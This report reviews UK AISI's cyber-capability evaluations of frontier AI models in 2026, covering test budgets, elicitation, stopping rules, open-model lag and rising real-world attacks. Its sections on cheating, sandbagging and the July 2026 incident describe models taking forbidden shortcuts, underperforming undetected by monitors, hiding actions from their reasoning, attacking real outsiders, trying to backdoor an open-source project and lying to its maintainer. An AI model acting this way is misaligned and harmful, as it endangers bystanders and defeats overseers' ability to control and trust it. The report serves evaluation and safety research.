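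The same token budget can also cost very different amounts of money depending on the model. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's prices for a range attempt of 100 million tokens: about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. An attacker who can retry freely might therefore do better with a model that scores lower at the same token cap.

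Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose attempts costing $2 succeed 2% of the time, those costing $10 succeed 20% of the time, and those costing $40 succeed half the time. The cost per success is $100 for the $2 attempts, $50 for the $10 attempts and $80 for the $40 attempts. Very small budgets waste money on attempts that stop too early, and very large ones waste it on attempts that have already gone wrong. In tests on difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget for each attempt increased.

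AISI suggests using the lowest point of this curve to choose a budget. This works for estimating what attacks would cost, but it can miss a dangerous ability. In the example, the $40 attempts succeed far more often than the $10 ones, and they might be the only ones that solve the hardest tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. This preserves comparisons with older models and shows what newer ones can do with larger budgets. Testing this way is expensive, so AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking that extra tokens no longer let a model solve new tasks.

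### The elicitation protocol

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) sets out how its staff should try to get the best performance from a model. They can change the prompt, add tools, generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research suggesting that such techniques can match the improvement from a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

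The protocol is a checklist. Researchers first choose a baseline for measuring improvement and a type of analysis, then run a small pilot study. They keep information about the test tasks from leaking into the tuning. Next, they look for major failures, such as an agent misusing a tool, and try the prompting techniques most likely to help. They also report unsuccessful experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them.

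A checklist makes experiments easier to compare, but it can't rule out a better scaffold. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and treats its advice on the more creative parts as provisional.

The right amount of elicitation also depends on the threat. A novice may know only how to type a request, while a well-funded group could build a system of several agents and pay for long runs. AISI uses elicitation experiments to model these differences. The highest score AISI can obtain is relevant to the well-funded group but would exaggerate what the novice could do alone.

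### Deciding when to stop repeating a test

With a larger computing budget, each unnecessary attempt wastes more compute. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduced optstop, an open-source program that works with Inspect and determines during an evaluation whether more attempts are worthwhile.

Evaluators usually fix the number of attempts per task in advance, but some success rates are much easier to estimate than others. After 20 attempts, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for a task with a 50% success rate and about 5 for a task with a 95% success rate. If both tasks get the same number of attempts, either the second gets more than it needs or the first gets too few.

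After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true success rate. It ends the evaluation early if the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. It applies these rules to repeated attempts at one task and to groups of tasks, using a statistical model that combines evidence across a group while allowing for differences between tasks.

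A model that solves a task once in 200 attempts on average has a 95% chance of failing ten times in a row, and its score could then seem to have settled at zero. Therefore, when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop requires more data before it stops.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch tested the program on evaluations of 200 items with ten attempts at each. It cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. These tests used public benchmarks, such as mathematics and science questions. The savings may be smaller for AISI's cyber tests, which often have only five attempts per task.

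The largest reduction in attempts would be risky in a test for dangerous abilities. Removing 97% of 2,000 attempts leaves 60, enough to cover at most 60 of the 200 items. That may be enough to estimate an average, but it could miss the one task that reveals a new skill. Even a precise estimate applies only to the scaffold and token cap used. If a model fails every attempt because it runs out of tokens, more attempts at the same cap won't show what it could do with a higher one.

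AISI lets evaluators try optstop on completed results first, or run it in a "shadow mode" that reports where it would have stopped while the full evaluation continues.

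## Cheating, holding back and out-of-bounds actions during tests

Testers also have to check how the agent behaved during the test, because it may have found the flag by a forbidden route or never really tried to find it. A larger budget or a better scaffold can't correct the score in either case.

### Three behaviours and an ambiguous rule

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach the goal by a shortcut the designers didn't mean to allow. Successful cheating inflates the score, because the model gets credit for a skill it didn't use. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers it.

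Agents can also act on systems outside the test, such as a real company's website. This often counts as cheating, and it can hurt people who never agreed to take part, whether or not it changes the score.

Suppose a prompt tells an agent to attack one simulated network and gives it internet access to download tools, but doesn't mention other uses of the internet. If the agent takes this as permission to look up the answer, it has cheated by AISI's definition, which depends on what the designers meant to allow. The definition makes sense for scoring, because looking up the answer inflates the score however the agent interpreted the prompt. But it is a poor basis for calling the model dishonest, and AISI accepts that the label "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply deceptive intent.

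If an agent misreads the rules and avoids a permitted technique, its score falls, but this isn't sandbagging because the poor performance wasn't deliberate. If a misreading leads the agent to act on outside systems, the effect on those systems is the same as if it had understood the rules, but the misreading does affect what the tester should expect next time.

One way to tell whether a model misread a rule or disregarded it is to make the rule clearer and run the test again. Anthropic did something similar after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. The model was reckless not to check, but it did respond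 to a clearer rule, going ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

### The July 2026 cheating study

AISI looked for attempted cheating in its capture-the-flag tests of five models. It had another language model read the full record of each run and mark any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

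| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 is 67 runs out of 475, and the other percentages are consistent with 475 runs per model. If so, the 6.3-point gap between the top and bottom of the table has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so it is probably real. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol is only seven runs and could easily be chance. The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because the 475 runs were likely repeated attempts at fewer than 100 tasks.

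AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. AISI refined the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. The rates are true lower bounds only if there are fewer remaining false alarms than missed cases.

Common kinds of cheating included searching the internet for a solution, attacking a machine that was not the target, and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure from the open internet, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have worked against a less secure system.

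More capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less. GPT-5.5 cheated less often than the weaker GPT-5.4, but the even stronger GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly more often than GPT-5.5. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a great deal, as well as its raw capability. That is plausible, though five models from two developers are too few to rule out a moderate trend.

Asking the models what they had done was unreliable. They didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks the models may have genuinely misunderstood ambiguous rules in some of these cases.

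The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable way to detect cheating. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

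### What manual review can guarantee

These findings cast doubt on every cyber score AISI has published. AISI responds that its staff manually review the transcripts of every published capability evaluation and that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating went undetected in the published results. The rates in the table therefore show how often models tried to cheat, so the 14.1% for GPT-5.4 doesn't mean that this share of its published successes was false.

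Reviewers may miss some cheating, and a rough calculation shows how much that could matter. GPT-5.5's rate of 11.4% is about 54 runs in 475. If reviewers missed five successful cheats among them, its overall score would be about one percentage point too high. But models may cheat more on tasks they can't otherwise solve. If all five fell among the 105 attempts at expert tasks, the expert score would be nearly five points too high. That is enough to reverse the order of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which were only a few successes apart, but it would hardly change the conclusion that both can do most expert tasks.

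Testers also have to decide how to score the cheats they find. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 60 are honest successes, 12 are successful cheats and 28 are failures. Its score is 72% if the cheats count as successes, 60% if they count as failures, and 68% if the tester excludes them (60/88). AISI doesn't say in its post which method it uses. Counting a cheat as a failure can understate the model's skill, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Closing the shortcut and running the task again would give a better answer, but evaluators are often short of time before a release.

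AISI acknowledges that the extra checking slows its work and can, at worst, invalidate an evaluation entirely. It cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected. It also warns that its combination of manual review and automated monitoring may become less effective as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

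### Evidence on holding back

When a model avoids a task, its score falls, which is easy to mistake for inability. The task avoidance AISI saw in the April 2025 RepliBench tests is not good evidence of sandbagging. Some models refused openly, and others skipped ethically dubious steps, as their developers may have trained them to do. Falsely claiming to have finished a task is dishonest, but it doesn't suggest that the model was trying to score low.

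For an inability argument, though, the motive makes little difference. If a model avoids a task in a share *a* of its runs and succeeds with probability *p* when it tries, its measured success rate is

s = (1 − a)p.

A model that avoids a third of its runs and succeeds in 60% of the others scores only 40%. If the tester can identify the avoided runs, they can divide 40% by two thirds to recover the 60%. That figure is a fair estimate of the model's ability unless the model mainly avoided runs it would have failed. If the model hides its lack of effort, the tester doesn't know how many runs it avoided and can't make the correction.

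In its trends report, AISI confirmed that models can subtly sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to, including open-weight models several generations behind the leading ones. It tried to detect sandbagging with a monitor that reads the model's output and reasoning, and with a "deception probe", a classifier that looks for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. With small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors got worse as tasks got harder. With a larger model on a complex task involving tools, both became less accurate. Detection is difficult partly because capable models also make unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and deliberate mistakes can look the same.

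AISI also looked for sandbagging by models that had not been told to do it. It ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no case in which a model reasoned in writing about intending to underperform. In a few transcripts, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

If the transcripts were a random sample, finding none in 2,700 would put the true rate below about 0.11% with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/2700)). That limit applies only to intentions that the model writes down and the monitor recognises. The later cheating study found that models often don't mention a forbidden action in their reasoning. If they are equally silent about holding back, the 2,700 clean transcripts are much weaker evidence that they don't do it. AISI says that models may be sandbagging in ways its monitors can't detect.

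OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra support that caution. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that when OpenAI instructed the model to underperform and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another. OpenAI said it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. These results are not evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to.

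### The July 2026 incident

A week after AISI published the cheating study, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. At the time, AISI's evaluators were comparing an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block requests to help with hacking.

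AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The agent had wrongly connected the project with the exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, and the maintainer rejected the code.

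AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. It found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The agents used a connection that AISI had given them, so they had not broken out of their sandbox.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The Hacker News rightly warns against treating these counts as rates, because many of the actions were part of one agent's continuous effort. AISI's run counts allow a slightly better comparison. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol did so in one of its 35. But these runs weren't independent either, because some agents reused accounts and other material that earlier agents had left for them on the internet, which made it easier to repeat the earlier agents' behaviour.

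### Loopholes or broken rules

AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence in pursuing their assigned goal. The tasks were hard, and in some runs AISI had given the agent the wrong instructions, which made it seem that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't think the wrong instructions fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the right ones. It believes the agent deceived people as a by-product of trying to solve the range, without being told to.

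In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier attributes the models' behaviour more to their instructions. After reading the prompt, which AISI published in its technical report, he concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had provided internet access and removed the classifiers.

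According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. An agent that read the prompt literally might have found nothing that forbade contacting a stranger. AISI accepts that this omission may have contributed to what happened.

But a list of permitted targets normally means that everything else is off limits, and a human security tester with the same instructions would not think they allowed an attack on a stranger's software. The loophole explanation also fits the agent's use of the internet better than what it did afterwards. When the bystander challenged the code, the agent denied the accusation and had a second invented person vouch for it. An agent that thought its actions were allowed would have had less reason to lie about them,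 unless it also thought the people were part of the exercise.

The agent's written reasoning leaves that possibility open. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent as saying that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, seemed more likely to be "genuinely real". The agent still appears to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

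If Schneier is right, clearer rules should largely solve the problem. AISI's later simulation with GPT-6 Astra tested this, using other models to simulate the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Gooding reports that Astra attacked software projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it. The explicit rule therefore prevented nearly all of the behaviour. But even without the rule, Astra considered whether its actions were in scope. In a set of runs chosen as likely to go out of bounds, it did so every time and tried to ask permission in 81%. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

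### The October follow-up

Mythos 5 responded differently when AISI made the facts clearer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments in simulated copies of the original evaluation. The researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would cause harm, according to the Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite warnings*.

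The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. While working on the task, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that the people were simulated. Its mistakes all favoured continuing the attack, as it never wrongly argued that a target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other models from more than one developer, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

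Anthropic analysed the same incident separately. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the model from a point in the transcript after its earlier attempts had failed, it began the attack in 83% of runs. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs. The 83% applies only to runs restarted from that point. In AISI's original 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action of any kind in about a fifth.

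The targets in all these experiments were simulated, so a model that reasoned that nobody would get hurt was right, even if its stated grounds were bad. Such a model might behave better with real people, although Mythos 5 had already behaved the same way with real people in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems the safer rule, because otherwise a model could excuse anything by saying that it was in a test.

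Anthropic had made a related mistake in July, when it said of the other incidents that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After further analysis, it withdrew that explanation, saying that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that a warning can stop even Mythos 5, but only if it is much stronger than a tester would normally think necessary.

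### Changes to AISI's test environment

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), it had made the three changes it promised in August.

The first change was tighter control of internet access, which staff must now justify for each evaluation. The second was monitoring that watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope. In July, AISI had learned of out-of-bounds actions through general security monitoring, after agents had been taking them for days. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that detecting such actions afterwards would not be enough (*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned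 Behavior During Testing*). The third change was to design evaluations and their environments on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. AISI now aims to limit in advance what the model could do.

AISI also began checking its older tests for similar behaviour. iTnews reported in August that it had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts.

Restricting the internet makes the tests safer but also less like a real attack, because a criminal's agent could download tools and look things up. AISI accepted this loss of realism when it ran its Zero Energy tests offline. The restrictions also make it harder to learn how models treat real outsiders. Evaluators can't responsibly repeat the July conditions, so they have to use simulations, which models often recognise.

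### What the incidents reveal about propensity

A capability score from a cyber range records whether the agent reached the goal. According to a reader's summary of AISI's technical report, posted beneath Schneier's article, Mythos 5 didn't find the flag in any run where it went out of bounds. A table of success rates would therefore show these runs as ordinary failures, even though anyone interested in loss of control would learn much more from them than from the successes.

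The runs showed that a model could deceive strangers for many hours when its instructions hadn't mentioned deception. Before July, AISI had not seen this so clearly in the real world. But the agent was still working on its assigned task, and there was no sign that it had any goal of surviving, copying itself or escaping its developer's control. A model without goals of its own may still do harm that nobody asked for if it pursues an assigned goal with little regard for limits.

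Models with similar capability scores can differ widely in how often they take harmful actions. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on The Last Ones. But in Anthropic's simulation of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5.

Propensity also depends heavily on the situation, so one test can't give a general figure for it. Gooding reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In its simulation of the July incident, AISI found that Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be right, because a model that stays within a clearly stated target may still misbehave when the task is very hard and the rules have a gap.

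The July rate of 10 runs in 122 therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use. It comes from difficult hacking tasks, with open internet access and some safeguards off. In the first search of its own records, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The two rates measure slightly different things, because Anthropic was looking for actual break-ins and AISI also counted failed attempts. Many of Anthropic's runs may also have given the model little reason to look beyond the test. To estimate how often a model would go out of bounds in another setting, a tester would need to know how often that setting gives the model both a reason and an opportunity to do so.

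## From test scores to real-world risk

AISI's cyber range results come from models following AISI's instructions in a sandbox, with their safeguards turned off. Concluding from these results that attacks on real organisations have become more likely requires several further assumptions: attackers can get the model or an equally capable one, its safeguards are missing or fail, real networks are similar enough to the range for the same skills to work, and defenders don't stop the attack in time.

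Suppose attackers make n attempts, an agent would get through on a share r of them if nobody interfered, and defenders stop a share d of those. The number of successful attacks is then

A = n × r × (1 − d).

Range scores are evidence about r. Access, safeguards and price mostly affect n, which can matter just as much. For example, a gang that attacks 50 networks a month by hand might be able to get into 10% of them if nobody intervened. If defenders stop half of those otherwise successful attacks, the gang averages 2.5 break-ins a month. Suppose the gang then switches to AI agents that could get into only 1% of networks, and that are noisy enough for defenders to stop 80% of those attacks. If attempts are now so cheap that the agents can try 2,000 networks a month, the average rises to four break-ins, even though the agents are less skilled and easier to detect than the people they replaced.

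### How far open models trail

OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse a customer's requests, monitor accounts and ban users. These safeguards don't work on an open-weight model once other people have copies. Access to advanced capabilities therefore depends heavily on how soon open models match the leading closed ones.

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, AISI runs an open model on its cyber tests, finds the leading closed model with about the same score, and counts the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

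The two ends of the 4-to-7-month lag come from different tests of GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time. On the narrow tasks, it matched closed models that were four months older. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI gives the network result less weight, but a real intrusion is more like the simulated network than a narrow task, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

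The headline figure fits DeepSeek's V4-Pro less well. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

The same lag in months can also mean a larger or smaller gap in skill, depending on how fast the leading models improve. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the leader's horizon is about 1.8 times as long as that of a model four months behind, and 2.8 times as long as that of a model seven months behind. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped well above that trend in April, so the gap was probably wider than this when GLM-5.2 came out in June. The matching method can't show how long open models will take to close the gap, because it counts only closed models that an open one has already matched. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict whether open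 models will repeat the April jump.

### Kimi K3

The next candidate, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, followed within weeks. UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July, before Moonshot published the weights, and found it well below the leading closed models but above GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
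| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, tasks in which the model could run its own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3's average falls between those of Opus 4.6 (16 steps) and the April version of Mythos Preview (22 steps), which came out about five and three months earlier, respectively. By AISI's matching method, it was therefore only three to five months behind on this test. But the leading models improved so quickly in those months that Kimi K3 was still far weaker than they were.

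ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 earned all its points at intermediate stages and never reached the most serious one, in which an attacker can run any code they choose. If its true success rate at that stage were above 7%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of never reaching it in 41 tasks.

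Kimi K3 fully solved The Last Ones once, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems. AISI had said much the same of Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic can still cut off a customer who misuses Mythos Preview, but TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, which it can't take back.

### Safeguards

The assumption that safeguards fail is easy to justify for open models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint tests. Developers can train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily.

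Closed models are harder to misuse. The public version of GPT-6 Astra will review code and write security fixes, but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy results came out, OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests.

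Criminals use closed models anyway. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the account holders had used its models at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage. These cases show that attackers gained access and that monitoring can find them, but not how many attackers Anthropic missed.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground marketplaces that sell jailbroken and custom models. Other sellers illegally resell access to closed models. These resellers hide the real customer from the developer, which makes bans less effective, although the developer's filters presumably still check each request.

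The assumption about safeguards therefore holds well for open models but only partly for closed ones. Because the strongest models are closed, the highest scores currently overstate the capabilities that most attackers can use.

### Tests on real systems

AISI checked how well its simulations carry over to real systems by having several models look for weaknesses in its own. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the institute's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data, and nobody had planted any weaknesses in it. Staff assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

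In the first of three methods, a commercial coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws. In the second, an autonomous agent explored the running system. In the third, a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action before it ran.

The autonomous agent and the supervised model both found a serious flaw that staff had not known about. An ordinary user could exploit it to reach other users' work and data, without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the five-step attack but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the flaw for less than £150 in tokens.

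Reading the source code produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws, and the most false alarms. Some reported flaws were deliberate design choices, and others were already guarded against elsewhere in the system. AISI had expected this to be the cheapest method, but it took the most human time because experienced engineers had to sort the reports.

This is better evidence of resemblance to real attacks than any cyber range provides, because the system and its flaws were real. It also covers a cloud platform, which Zero Energy did not include. But it covers only one platform, the attacker started inside it, and AISI gives no success rates. An outsider would also rarely have the private source code that the first method relied on.

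Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra are a useful cross-check because a different organisation ran them on ordinary commercial software and hardware. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, which are flaws that a product's makers don't yet know about, including one in the latest version of a widely used database system. An attacker with network access to the database could have used that flaw to run commands on the server.

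The test set-up made some of these successes easier. GPT-6 Astra also broke into the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so an attack on an ordinary user would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

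The two exercises are strong evidence that the skills AISI measures also exist outside simulations. They don't show what share of real organisations a model could break into. In December, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said some British company networks would "perhaps likely" fall to the newest models working alone, according to Help Net Security. He based this judgement on the security that the NCSC usually finds.

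### Whether defenders would stop it

The evidence is weakest on how models would fare against defenders, because nobody has been monitoring AISI's cyber ranges for attacks. Haigh said the Zero Energy results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

AISI's cloud exercise gives a little direct evidence about detection. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials. An organisation using the more advanced system would have had a chance to respond if somebody had read the alerts.

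GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%, although the newer model reached 100% on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. At least on these tasks, models have improved much faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. This gap mainly helps organisations that monitor their networks well.

Defenders are also short of staff. Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Google's security firm Mandiant, said in November that firms that help hacked organisations were turning away most requests (Hindustan Times, *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*). An alarm helps less when nobody is free to act on it, so a large rise in attacks can lower the share that defenders stop.

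Defenders could use agents too, but the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects them to be slower to do so. Companies need evidence that an automated defence is safe before they let it act, whereas attackers don't mind breaking a victim's systems. Chismon calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

### Attacks since September 2026

If all the premises held, attacks should be rising, and on 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers combined "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security professionals originally wrote to test their clients' defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

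The NCSC stressed that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel. They exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker didn't already have. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the weaknesses involved, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems.

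In the formula, n has gone up. A campaign that the security firm CrowdStrike described in November fits this pattern. Since mid-October, a group allegedly working for Chinese intelligence had used an AI tool to break into several government agencies and companies, and had targeted hundreds of other organisations. Most of its attempts presumably failed.

The rise therefore only partly supports inferring real-world risk from AISI's scores. It confirms that attackers can get capable models and that many real organisations are easy targets. But the most striking scores of 2026 are for closed models on hard problems, while attackers are mostly using cheaper models on easy problems. AISI's price comparisons, in which some open models cost a small fraction of what closed ones did, may have been a better guide to what happened in the autumn than its record scores.

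The NCSC had forecast something similar in May 2025, when it wrote that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In November 2026, it still expected states and criminals to be more likely to use AI to scale up existing techniques than to find new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Irregular's results show that the best models can find new flaws, but attackers have little reason to pay for that while old ones still work.

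It is hard to tell how many attacks involve AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) notes that AI help often leaves no trace in the data that security products collect, so the true number is probably higher than any firm can prove. The point about missing traces is sound, although Sophos sells security products and benefits if the threat looks serious. People can also overcount by blaming AI before investigators have finished.

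The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions, shows how difficult it is to establish AI's role in a real attack. The department took a range of services offline after detecting an intrusion attempt on 26 November, and found no evidence of compromised personal data (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Four days later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. But the government hasn't identified the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding.

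The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*, and 80 in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, and both years ended before the autumn rise. If the two figures are comparable, serious attacks on Britain fell by about 60% in a year when AISI's cyber scores rose faster than ever, which would mean that scores and damage don't move together from year to year.

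### The NCSC's advice and forecast

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them. In the response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh argued that progress in AI changes every organisation's risk calculation. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

He advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. He also advised them to watch continuously for intruders, make sure they can isolate and recover a compromised system, and take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent.

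The November guidance had added measures aimed specifically at agents, such as planting fake credentials or files where no legitimate user would go. An agent that touches them reveals its presence and wastes some of its budget.

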